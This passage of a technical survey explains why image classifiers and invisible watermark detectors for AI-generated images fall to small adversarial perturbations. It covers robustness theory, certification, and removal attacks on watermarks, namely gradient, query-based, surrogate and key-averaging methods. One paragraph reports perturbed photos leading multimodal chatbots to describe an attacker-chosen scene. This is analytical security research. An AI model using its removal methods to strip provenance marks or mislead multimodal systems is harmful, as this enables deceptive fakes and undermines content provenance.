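where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If the images vary equally in d directions and not at all in the others, the formula gives d. For an unprotected CIFAR-10 network the answer was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class gave about 10. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in nearly every direction, and Salvatore and colleagues infer that any picture of a dog must be close to it.

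The figure of 3,060 is partly a result of the vulnerability it is supposed to explain. Each sample begins as noise, which varies in every direction. If a tiny change is enough to make the network classify it as a cat, the finished samples are still almost pure noise and will have nearly the full dimension.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attack better had high-confidence regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust, and those regions were further from random starting points. In the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional regions looked like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise. It is uncertain whether the lower dimension causes robustness or results from it, because nobody had trained these networks to have smaller regions. Robust networks are also less confident in general, typically 60% to 70% on test pictures they classify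 correctly, so a fixed 90% threshold excludes more of the inputs they assign to each class.

Salvatore and colleagues also calculated the expected squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoidal region. It drops from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises from a few to all 3,072. An attack limited to 8 levels per value can move an image a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. In this model, dimension alone brings the region much closer, but not as close as real attacks require.

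### Interference between crowded features

The newest of the main explanations looks inside the network. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept such as "fur" corresponds to a direction in that space. A network may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. Since only n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, the others have to overlap. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, then what the network reads for feature j is:

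reading of j = aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference, which stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. But if 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, an attacker who activates each at a strength of 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j were fully present. The perturbation looks like noise because it consists of faint traces of many unrelated features.

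Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the training data, the networks packed more of them in and generally became easier to attack. Training the networks against attacks reduced the packing. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robust versions had less superposition, and only indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to separate a layer's activity into individual features, and found that it reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but it is only a proxy, because nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real network.

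Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the perturbations themselves. Their synthetic task supplies several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A network compresses the input with a matrix E into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes each class's score with a row of weights w. The best perturbation of a given L2 size for moving the answer from class j to class k is:

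δ proportional to Eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this direction. Their cosine similarity to it (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

Close agreement is expected because the network is linear. The formula is the network's gradient, which the attack follows whether or not the features overlap. Overlap affects which parts of the input change. Without it, the perturbation would alter only the evidence for classes j and k, and by the time the network changed its answer, the correct answer would have changed too. When features overlap, the attack also alters evidence for unrelated classes, so the network's answer can become wrong while the correct answer stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in image classifiers with an artificially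 narrow layer. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

The interference account and the one from Ilyas and colleagues could both be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that toy networks trained against attacks represent fewer features, and that they drop the non-robust features, which also interfere most with the others. A faint but predictive pattern may be worth storing only if it can share space with another feature.

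### Transfer and universal perturbations

Transfer is the tendency of a perturbation made against one model to fool another. It lets an attacker who cannot inspect a model compute the perturbation on a surrogate instead.

High-dimensional geometry does little to explain why perturbations transfer between models. It may guarantee that each network assigns a wrong label somewhere close to an image, but not that two networks do so in the same direction. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02, so if the directions that fool each network were arbitrary, a perturbation made for one network would work no better than noise on another.

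Predictive features explain transfer better, since two networks that learn from similar photographs will find many of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on pictures that they had perturbed with a ResNet-50 and relabelled. The kinds that learned most from those pictures were also the ones that ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often. Five kinds of network are a small sample, but Nakkiran's result is consistent with the same explanation, since a new network learned nothing from perturbations built not to transfer. In the synthetic networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the rate of transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements of features became more alike. Similar data lead to similar arrangements, so this result plausibly has the same cause.

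A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a classifier's label for most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such patterns in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) by going through a collection of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest further change that did, then brought the total back within a set limit. With a limit of 10 levels out of 255, the finished patterns changed the labels of roughly 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. Many also worked on networks other than the one they were built for.

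A fully linear classifier would automatically have universal perturbations, because its slopes are the same at every image. A neural network's slopes vary between images, so local linearity explains a universal pattern only if the harmful directions at different images largely coincide. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that these directions overlap enough for a small number of them to capture much of the variation. Shared features would produce this overlap. If a faint texture counts as evidence for "cat", it can do so in a picture of a lorry or a lake. The formula from Stevinson and colleagues also applies across images, since E and w belong to the network and the formula does not include the image.

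### Training against attacks

If networks are vulnerable because they learn fragile features, one remedy is to make those features useless during training. Adversarial training does this by solving a min-max problem, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard formulation:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. As in the worst-case objective for watermark detectors, every training step needs a new search for damaging perturbations, usually a few rounds of projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with ten rounds of search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

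Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. In the earlier calculation, averaging 3,072 numbers separated two classes almost perfectly, but an attacker could reverse the result with a shift of five levels. Adversarial training against shifts of that size would make a network stop using the average. If the best remaining feature is visible to people and right 90% of the time, accuracy on clean pictures falls from nearly 100% to 90%.

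*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary classifiers. Where there was a published accuracy for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet with a budget of 4. The gap was 14 points on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 labels. The published figures come from different training recipes, so these are not controlled experiments. Still, a robust model beat its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, each by about 0.4 points.

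This loss is not always mathematically necessary. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple pair of classes for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one. Nobody knows how much of the gap on real photographs is avoidable.

### Defences that did not last

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and researchers have proposed many defences that need less. Some process the image before it reaches the classifier, some add randomness, and some try to detect and reject altered images. Many looked strong when first published, usually because their inventors had tested them with attacks designed for undefended networks.

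Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified a common reason that defences fail. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the misclassified images that lie near each original. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a simple gradient attack fails. But the attacker can apply the rounding when computing the network's output and leave it out when computing the gradient, which gives an approximate gradient that is often accurate enough. If the defence instead applies a random change to each image, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

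"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

Later inventors knew that they had to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined, even though most of the inventors had attempted such tests. They tailored an attack to each defence by identifying the part it relied on and choosing a loss that targeted that part directly. The resulting attack was often simpler than the one the inventors had used. The 13 defences were chosen as instructive examples and not at random, so the result is not a failure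 rate for the whole field. It does show that even a well-informed inventor's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

The public leaderboard RobustBench was a response to this record. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One of them uses no gradients, so obscuring a model's gradients does not stop it. Defences can overfit to a fixed set of attacks, so the organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Any such figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack could still lower it.

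### A certificate from random noise

A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that no perturbation below a stated size can change the decision on a given image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a method that works with any classifier.

A smoothed classifier uses an existing classifier to label many copies of an image x, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. It then returns the most common label, A. The probability that a noisy copy receives label A is p, which we assume is above ½.

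Now an attacker adds a perturbation δ with L2 norm r, and we want to know how far the probability of A can fall. Normal noise has the same spread in every direction, so noisy copies of x and x + δ differ only in their position along the direction of δ, where the copies of x + δ are shifted forward by r. The worst possible classifier would give label A to a share p of the copies of x, but to as few copies of x + δ as possible. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this classifier would assign A to everything behind some cut-off point t along that direction and another label to everything in front.

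Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and measure t from x. The cut-off has to satisfy Φ(t/σ) = p, so t = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). For copies of x + δ, the centre has moved forward by r, and the probability of A becomes:

Φ((t − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above ½ as long as the quantity in brackets is positive. Label A therefore remains the most common one for every perturbation whose L2 norm is below:

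R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Any real classifier does at least as well as the worst one, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's weights or the attacker's method.

If σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and 99% of noisy copies receive label A, the certified radius is about 1.16, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by 0.003, or three-quarters of one level out of 255. Tests on ImageNet commonly allow changes of up to 4 levels per value, which can give an L2 norm of up to 6.1, about five times the certified radius.

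More confidence in the label does not raise the radius enough, because the method can only estimate p from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive label A, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A radius of 6.1 would require a σ of about 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly labelled under any perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.5.

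Other methods obtain certificates by tracing how a range of inputs passes through each layer of a network. Whatever the method, certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. It cannot exceed accuracy under an attack with the same budget, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out. A model's true robustness lies between these two figures.

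### Robust accuracy today

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 45.8% of images correctly under attack. The table lists the leading RobustBench models, as Bunzel recorded them in July 2026, and a larger ImageNet model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). All the scores under attack come from AutoAttack. The budget is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

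| Images and budget | Best ordinary classifier, clean images | Robust model, clean images | Robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels (RobustBench) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels (Wang and colleagues) | 91.0% | 83.9% | 71.0% |

An unprotected network usually scores close to zero under these attacks. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues studied has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training has improved robustness a lot, but the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies a quarter of the test images under barely visible perturbations. Progress on the leaderboard has also slowed, and its newest entry dates from 2024.

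Training with more computation makes models more robust, though it is unclear how far this can go. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. To save computation, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks, then finished with a short period on full-size images with stronger attacks. They used about 12 times the computation of the previous best model and beat its score under attack by 11.4 percentage points, with no sign of a limit at the largest scale they tried. The model also held up well against perturbations measured by the L2 norm, which they had not trained it to resist.

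Bartoldson and colleagues were less optimistic about CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results and used them to design a network that reached 74% accuracy under attack, then a record. The curves level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The estimate assumes 2024 methods, so a better training method could change it.

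In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy also levels off at around 90%. In about a tenth of the attacked pictures, the perturbation had changed what the picture seemed to show. When the images are 32 by 32 pixels and the network is fairly robust, a perturbation of 8 levels can be enough to change a horse so much that people no longer call it a horse. The original labels of those images are arguably no longer correct, and a perfect score on the benchmark would not be desirable.

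Models that handle both pictures and text are also vulnerable. CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image matches a caption, was trained on a vast collection of captioned images instead of a fixed list of labels. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple matching caption. Salvatore and colleagues produced images that looked like noise to people but scored at least 0.6 against "a photo of a bedroom". They could do the same for a string of random letters.

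Attacks can also fool commercial chatbots whose internals are secret. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows targeted attacks in which perturbed pictures led GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 to describe a scene the attacker chose. Given the same altered photograph of a pizza, all three models, each from a different company, described elephants in their natural surroundings. These examples do not establish how often such attacks succeed.

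## Why an invisible watermark inherits the weakness

The argument that carries adversarial perturbations over to watermarks has four premises:

1. A watermark detector is a classifier of pixels.
2. Close to every marked image lies an image that the detector classifies as unmarked.
3. An attacker can find such an image.
4. The image the attacker finds is still usable.

An attacker can remove a watermark if all four conditions hold for it. There is an objection to each condition, and the most serious objections concern watermarks that have no unmarked original and detectors that depend on a secret key.

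### The detector as a classifier

*Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) describes both classifiers and watermark detectors as functions that take a vector and return −1 or +1, with a boundary between the inputs that give each result. Many detectors first convert the pixels into frequencies or run an image generator in reverse, but they still take pixels as input and return one of two answers.

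This weakness may not carry over to watermarks. Training fits a network's boundary to the available examples and leaves its shape elsewhere to chance, but a watermark's designer can choose the boundary. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) measured how much this matters in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* Broken Arrows, a hand-designed scheme from 2008, projects an image onto a set of secret directions and counts the image as marked if the resulting vector points close enough to one of several secret axes. Gesny and Giboulot compared it with two neural schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, on 200 photographs. They scaled every mark to a PSNR of 42 decibels, a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels, and set the false positive rate at one in a million. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector, including the secret key of Broken Arrows.

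Removing the neural marks took a change of about a quarter of a level (around 60 decibels), while removing Broken Arrows took about 2.5 levels (around 40 decibels), ten times as much. Like other neural classifiers, the neural detectors have blind spots close to marked images, so an attacker can evade detection while leaving most of the mark in place. Broken Arrows has no such blind spots, so the attacker has to undo the mark itself. Good design can therefore avoid part of the weakness, but an attacker with the key can still remove the mark with a change of about the mark's own size.

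### The unmarked original

For a post-hoc watermark, simple logic shows that a small removing change exists. If x is the original image and f(x) is the marked copy, a working system needs three things:

the detector accepts f(x)

the detector rejects x

the distance between x and f(x) is at most ε

If x is the original image and f(x) is the marked copy, adding δ = x − f(x) to the copy restores the original. This removes the mark with a change no larger than the mark. It works against every detector, regardless of its design or training, except in the rare case where the detector mistakes the original for a marked image.

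An ordinary classifier does not have this problem, because a picture of a cat need not have a picture of a dog within two levels of it, and people can tell the animals apart while ignoring faint changes. But "marked" describes how an image was made, and the only evidence of it in the pixels is a pattern that nobody can see. In the terms that Ilyas and colleagues use, an invisible watermark is a non-robust feature by design, at least against an attacker who can change the image as much as the mark does. Adversarial training makes a classifier stop relying on such features, but a watermark detector has to rely on this one because it has no other evidence to use.

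The limit is tighter still for a detector that has to prevent forgery as well as removal. Suppose that it gives the right answer after any change of size η or less, whether the attacker starts from the marked copy or from the original. The image halfway between them is half the mark's size away from each. If η were that large, the detector would have to both accept and reject the halfway image. So:

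η < ½ × ‖f(x) − x‖

For a mark of 42 decibels, the detector can at best resist both attacks up to a root-mean-square change of about one level. If attackers can make larger changes, no detector can perfectly satisfy the worst-case training objective.

In *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, Miller identified two possible ways a mark could withstand an attacker who knows how the detector works. Either the nearest unmarked image is usually so far from the original that its quality is unacceptable, or finding a nearby unmarked image takes an infeasible amount of computation.

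An invisible post-hoc mark more or less rules out the first protection. The original is itself unmarked, so the nearest unmarked image is at least as close to the marked copy as the original is. That puts it at most twice the mark's size from the original. With a mark of 42 decibels, the worst case is about 36 decibels, which few attackers would mind. Miller mentions that the inventors of dither modulation suggested such attacks would leave the image further from the original than the mark did. Later tests found that the extra damage was quite small. Computational difficulty is therefore the only real protection left.

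This argument does not extend to generation-time watermarks. The generator produces a marked image directly, so there is no unmarked original x to return to, and the nearest unmarked image could in principle look very different. The existence of a small change that removes the mark therefore no longer follows from how the system works, and proofs that cover such marks have to start from other assumptions.

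Existing generation-time marks can have the weakness anyway. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, turns a list of random starting numbers into a picture. The PRC watermark chooses the signs of those numbers to form a codeword, and the detector works backwards from the picture to read them. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) points out that this reveals the detector's boundary, because anyone who knows the scheme knows that a bit changes where a starting number crosses zero. GS++, a related scheme, has the same problem. So outsiders may be able to remove the mark even if they provably cannot tell marked images from unmarked ones.

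One defence mixes the starting numbers with a secret matrix, so the codeword lies in the signs of combinations the attacker does not know. This hides the boundary only until the attacker estimates the matrix well enough. The same paper describes an attack that tries to estimate the matrix from random noise just strong enough to evade the detector occasionally.

### A correlation detector worked through

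A small change that removes the watermark can exist without being easy to find, as the simplest kind of detector shows. *Fraternal Twins* (2017), an earlier version of the paper by Quiring and colleagues, describes such a detector. The encoder adds a secret pattern w to the image, and the detector multiplies the image by w, value by value, and adds up the results.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has n = 786,432 values. A secret key generates a random pattern of +1s and −1s, which the encoder adds to the image. Each value changes by one grey level, so the PSNR is about 48 decibels.

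The detector first subtracts a smoothed copy of the picture. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so this removes most of the photograph and leaves the pattern nearly intact. Call what remains the residue, r. Suppose that the photograph's share of the residue is independent from one value to the next, with a standard deviation s of 10 levels. The detector's score is:

z = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (s × √n)

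Without a mark, the terms in the sum are as often positive as negative and mostly cancel. Dividing by s√n gives z an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With the mark, each rᵢ contains an extra wᵢ, and wᵢ × wᵢ is always 1, so the sum grows by n:

z ≈ n / (s × √n) = √n / s = 887 / 10 ≈ 89

A marked image therefore scores about 89 standard deviations above the unmarked average. If the threshold is 5 standard deviations, about one unmarked image in 3.5 million is a false positive. The table shows what several changes do to the marked image, leaving out the very small effect of the ±1 patterns on s.

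| Change to the marked image | PSNR of the change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 10 | 28.1 dB | 63 |
| Subtract a wrong ±1 pattern | 48.1 dB | 89 |
| Subtract 95% of the secret pattern | 48.6 dB | 4 |
| Subtract the whole secret pattern | 48.1 dB | 0 |
| Subtract the secret pattern twice | 42.1 dB | −89 |

The noise is ten times as strong as the mark and easy to see, but it only raises the residue's standard deviation from 10 to about 14, so the score stays far above the threshold. To lower the score to 5 with noise alone, an attacker would need a standard deviation of about 177 levels, which would destroy the picture, whereas an attacker using the secret pattern needs a change of only one level.

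This is the linear classifier described earlier with equal weights, the case where an aligned perturbation has its greatest advantage over random noise. Spreading the mark evenly over every value makes it very resistant to accidental damage, but also very vulnerable to anyone who knows the pattern, for the same reason.

Subtracting too much of the watermark fails if the detector also flags large negative scores. *LiBRA* (2026) points out that when a watermark carries a string of bits, the fully inverted string is as recognisable as the original, so a removal attack should aim to leave about half the bits matching, as would happen by chance.

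### Whether a secret key hides the change

In the example, a one-level change is enough to lower the score, but only if the attacker knows w. There are 2^786,432 possible patterns, and subtracting a wrong one typically shifts the score by about 0.1, so guessing won't work.

This is a good objection where a key exists, but Gesny and Giboulot note that modern neural detectors have no separate key. Only the secrecy of the network's weights protects the mark, so publishing the detector compromises the whole system. An attacker who has the weights can compute a harmful direction directly by backpropagation.

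A key can also leak. Suppose that a company uses the same pattern on every image and an attacker collects k marked images of the same size. At each position, the attacker averages the k residues. The pattern contributes the same +1 or −1 every time, so it survives the averaging, while the photographs' contribution shrinks:

average residue at position i = wᵢ + noise with standard deviation 10/√k

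With 100 images, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the sign of the average matches the pattern at 84% of positions. With 400 images, it matches at about 98%. Without querying the detector or seeing any originals, the attacker can subtract the 400-image estimate from another marked image, which leaves a score of about 4, below the threshold. The attacker can also forge the watermark by adding the estimate to an unmarked photograph, which produces a score of about 85.

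Designers can respond by varying the pattern. Broken Arrows has several secret patterns and uses the one closest to the image. Gowal and colleagues made SynthID's mark depend on the image's content, and trained the system so that a mark taken from one image is unlikely to work on another. They also recommend that the same prompt and random seed always produce exactly the same marked image. Otherwise an attacker could generate the picture repeatedly and compare the copies to see how their marks differ.

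### Finding the boundary with yes-or-no questions

Varying the pattern between images does not help if the attacker can query the detector many times about one image. Cox and Linnartz introduced this attack, later called the sensitivity attack, in 1997, when watermarks were being proposed for copy protection. Recording devices would have contained detectors and refused to copy marked films or music, so anyone who bought a device could have tested files on it.

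To attack the correlation detector, the attacker first finds an image at the detection threshold. For example, they can blend the marked image with an unrelated unmarked one and adjust the mix, halving the range of possible mixes with each query. At the threshold, even a tiny change in the score can change the detector's answer. The attacker then raises one value in the image slightly. The pattern at that position is probably +1 if the detector still finds the mark, and −1 if it doesn't. Repeating this for every position takes 786,432 queries, one for each value, instead of a search through 2^786,432 patterns. The blended image can look terrible, because the attacker uses it only to learn the pattern, then subtracts that pattern from the clean marked copy.

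A later version, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, treats removal as a search for the smallest change t that brings the image to the boundary:

minimise ‖t‖₂² subject to: the score of f(x) + t equals the threshold

The attacker starts with a random direction and finds where it crosses the boundary. The attacker then adjusts one value slightly and searches for the crossing point again to see whether the boundary is closer. Doing this for every value gives the slopes that backpropagation would have supplied. One round is enough if the boundary is flat, but if it is curved, the attacker repeats the process. *Fraternal Twins* notes that the attack is certain to find the smallest change only for convex boundaries, but has also worked against detectors with polynomial and even fractal boundaries.

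Westfeld (2006), in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, describes such an attack on a real scheme. The organisers of BOWS ("Break Our Watermarking System") published three marked greyscale images and an online detector. Entrants had to remove the mark from all three images while keeping the PSNR above 30 decibels. The mark was extremely robust, since random noise removed it only at a PSNR of 17 to 20 decibels, and it survived darkening that left just a few almost black shades.

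Westfeld's first attempt at a sensitivity attack gave contradictory results. He changed individual frequency components of the image, and for 308 of the 4,096 he tested, both an increase and a decrease removed the mark. That cannot happen with a simple correlation detector. He suspected that the scheme's decoding step was in effect randomising the boundary, a countermeasure other researchers had proposed. He got round this by starting with very large changes to three to five components, then looking for others to change as well so that each change could be smaller.

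After about 100,000 queries per image, he had removed all three marks at 57 to 61 decibels. About 95% of the pixels were unchanged, and none had changed by more than 4 levels. The root-mean-square change was roughly a hundred times smaller than with the noise needed for the same result. From the end of March, the limit was 3,000 queries a day, so 100,000 queries from one internet address would take about a month.

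### Two fields with the same attacks

Researchers studying adversarial perturbations had started from classifiers and took little notice of this work. *SurFree* (2020), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, observes that the watermarking literature that began in 1997 already contained the main techniques of today's query attacks on classifiers: searching for the boundary by repeated halving, estimating the slope there, and reducing the number of dimensions to search. It describes HopSkipJump, a well-known classifier attack, as very similar to the Blind Newton attack.

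Quiring and colleagues formally describe watermark removal as a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change that produces the label "unmarked". The same methods therefore apply to classifiers and watermark detectors when the attacker sees only the final answers.

| Attacker's aim | Name for classifiers | Name for watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the boundary with a small change | Evasion attack | Oracle attack |
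| Reconstruct the boundary from answers | Model extraction | Watermark estimation |

The researchers then tested whether methods from one field would work in the other. In one experiment, they attacked Broken Arrows with a surrogate model, a method from classifier research. They trained a small neural network to distinguish marked from unmarked images that shared one key, then followed its gradient until the real detector no longer found the mark. This worked on all 250 test images, at an average of 39 decibels. The attacker needed to know nothing about the scheme except that the mark was in the high frequencies.

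Quiring and Rieck, in *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, repeated the attack with a new surrogate and two test sets. The surrogate classified only 87% of the images correctly in one set and 75% in the other, but the attack still removed the mark from every image they tried. The changes that removed the marks averaged 38.8 and 35.6 decibels, compared with 43 for the original marks, so they were about 1.6 and 2.3 times as large as the marks. They were larger partly because the surrogate only approximates the pattern.

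Quiring and Rieck also noticed that a perturbation does not fool Broken Arrows if it only exploits a weakness in the surrogate. Transfer between two neural classifiers can rely on weaknesses they share, but a hand-designed detector need not share any with the surrogate. The attack works because the surrogate has learned something about the actual pattern, and it had to continue until the surrogate was highly confident that the mark was gone.

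Defences moved between the fields as well. Quiring and colleagues borrowed one from machine learning that checks whether an input is a plausible image before classifying it. Because sensitivity attacks send many distorted pictures, they modified a watermark detector to give random answers whenever a picture was too far from ordinary edits of the marked image. In a test on 50 images, the Blind Newton attack removed every mark when the detector was unprotected. With a well-chosen distance limit, the attack removed none, and the detector did not mistake any ordinary edit for an attack. However, the attack was not adapted to get round the new defence, and many classifier defences have looked strong in such tests.

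In the other direction, they used a watermarking defence that detects an unusual number of queries near the boundary to protect decision trees, a simple kind of classifier. Without the defence, an existing attack could reconstruct all five trees completely. When the defence blocked suspicious users, the attack recovered at most a fifth of any tree. They then let the attacker send 40 harmless queries for every attack query, which recovered the smallest tree completely and between 8% and 48% of the others. An attacker who also had half of the training data could reconstruct all five.

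### Whether the result is usable, and who has the advantage

An attacker who knows exactly how the encoder changed the image can subtract that change, and viewers who could not see the mark will not notice its removal. For this attacker, the last premise is nearly automatic. Real attackers usually have to estimate the change, and the surrogate experiments showed that they then alter the image more than the mark did. A designer could hope that this extra damage will make the picture worthless.

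How much damage an attacker can accept depends on their goal. Someone spreading a fake news photograph needs it to be believable, not to match the generator's output pixel for pixel. Norms and PSNR can also exaggerate the damage. Westfeld found that rotating the contest images by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees removed the marks. Few people would notice such a small rotation, but it lowered their PSNR below the 30 decibels that the contest required.

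The owner of a watermark has some advantages over the owner of a classifier. A watermark encoder alters every image to make it easier for the detector to recognise, whereas nobody can alter a stop sign to suit a particular network. Broken Arrows pushes each image as far inside the detection region as the distortion limit allows. The owner can also keep the detector private, limit queries or look for suspicious patterns in them. Gowal and colleagues rely on such controls for SynthID.

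Secrecy is also more important for a watermark than for a classifier. Researchers routinely test classifiers against attackers who know everything about them, and a robust classifier can still withstand small changes. But as Quiring and colleagues observe, an attacker who knows the original image or the watermark can already defeat the watermarking scheme. Miller imagined avoiding this problem with a detector whose score has many shallow local minima. An encoder would move the image to a nearby local maximum, and an attacker trying to lower the score would get stuck in a minimum still above the detection threshold. He knew of no system that worked this way. Trained classifiers do not seem to have this property by accident, since Mądry and colleagues found that gradient attacks from many different starting points reached similar results.

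A company can replace its detector whenever it learns of a new attack, and the new version may find marks that the old one missed, but it cannot change the marks in images that people have already downloaded. Gowal and colleagues therefore give priority to problems that only the encoder can fix, such as marks that are too similar to one another. Even after a company improves its encoder, it still has to detect marks from every earlier version, and those marks keep any weaknesses they had.

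## How much the attacker must know: experiments from full access to none

The BOWS contestants attacked a single hand-designed mark on three greyscale pictures. Since 2023, researchers have tested attacks on the neural watermarks proposed for AI-generated images, giving the attacker progressively less access. The experiments range from attackers who have a copy of the detector to attackers who have only a marked image and software that anyone can download.

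### With a copy of the detector

Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, gave the attacker a working decoder but not the payload it checks for. An attacker can have this access in practice, because the decoder for the watermark in Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, is public, and a company that puts its detector in an app or shares it with partners may lose control of it. The experiments tested two neural post-hoc schemes, HiDDeN with a 30-bit payload and UDH with a 256-bit payload, on 100 photographs from each of three collections, scaled down to 128 by 128 pixels.

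An attacker who flipped every bit would leave a recognisable inverted payload. Jiang and colleagues proposed a two-sided detector that catches this by flagging an image if too many or too few bits match, and then designed an attack to evade it. The attacker picks a random bit string and uses projected gradient descent to find the smallest L∞ change that makes the decoder output that string. A random string will match about half of the true payload, whatever that payload is.

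With 30 bits, a two-sided detector that keeps its false positive rate below one in 10,000 can flag only images with at least 26 matching bits or at most 4. A random string falls in those ranges about 6 times in 100,000, as often as an unmarked image does. Once the decoder reads a random string from a watermarked image, the detector can't use the payload to distinguish that image from an unmarked one.

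In the tests, the attack succeeded about as often as this kind of calculation predicts, with changes too small to see. When Jiang and colleagues limited ordinary edits (JPEG compression, noise, blur and brightness changes) to the same average L∞ size, the edits removed no marks. Training the decoder against the attack made the attacker need larger changes, but they were still small and the attack succeeded just as often. HiDDeN dates from 2018 and the pictures are tiny, but Gesny and Giboulot's results for Videoseal and TrustMark suggest that newer schemes do little better once the attacker has the detector.

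### With only the detector's answers

Jiang and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump, a classifier attack that resembles the older Blind Newton attack, for an attacker who can submit images and see only whether the detector finds a mark. The attacker starts with a copy of the marked image, compressed so heavily that the detector misses the mark. They then move this copy step by step back towards the marked image, keeping it on the undetected side of the boundary. The removal rate is therefore 100% by design, and the queries only improve the copy's image quality.

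Image quality improves quickly. After 30 queries per image, the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 8 levels out of 255 for COCO photographs with a HiDDeN mark. Removing nearly as many marks took changes of about 28 levels with random noise, 54 with JPEG compression, 101 with blur and 112 with brightness changes. Westfeld had used thousands of times as many queries, but his changes were much fainter and his target could survive far stronger noise.

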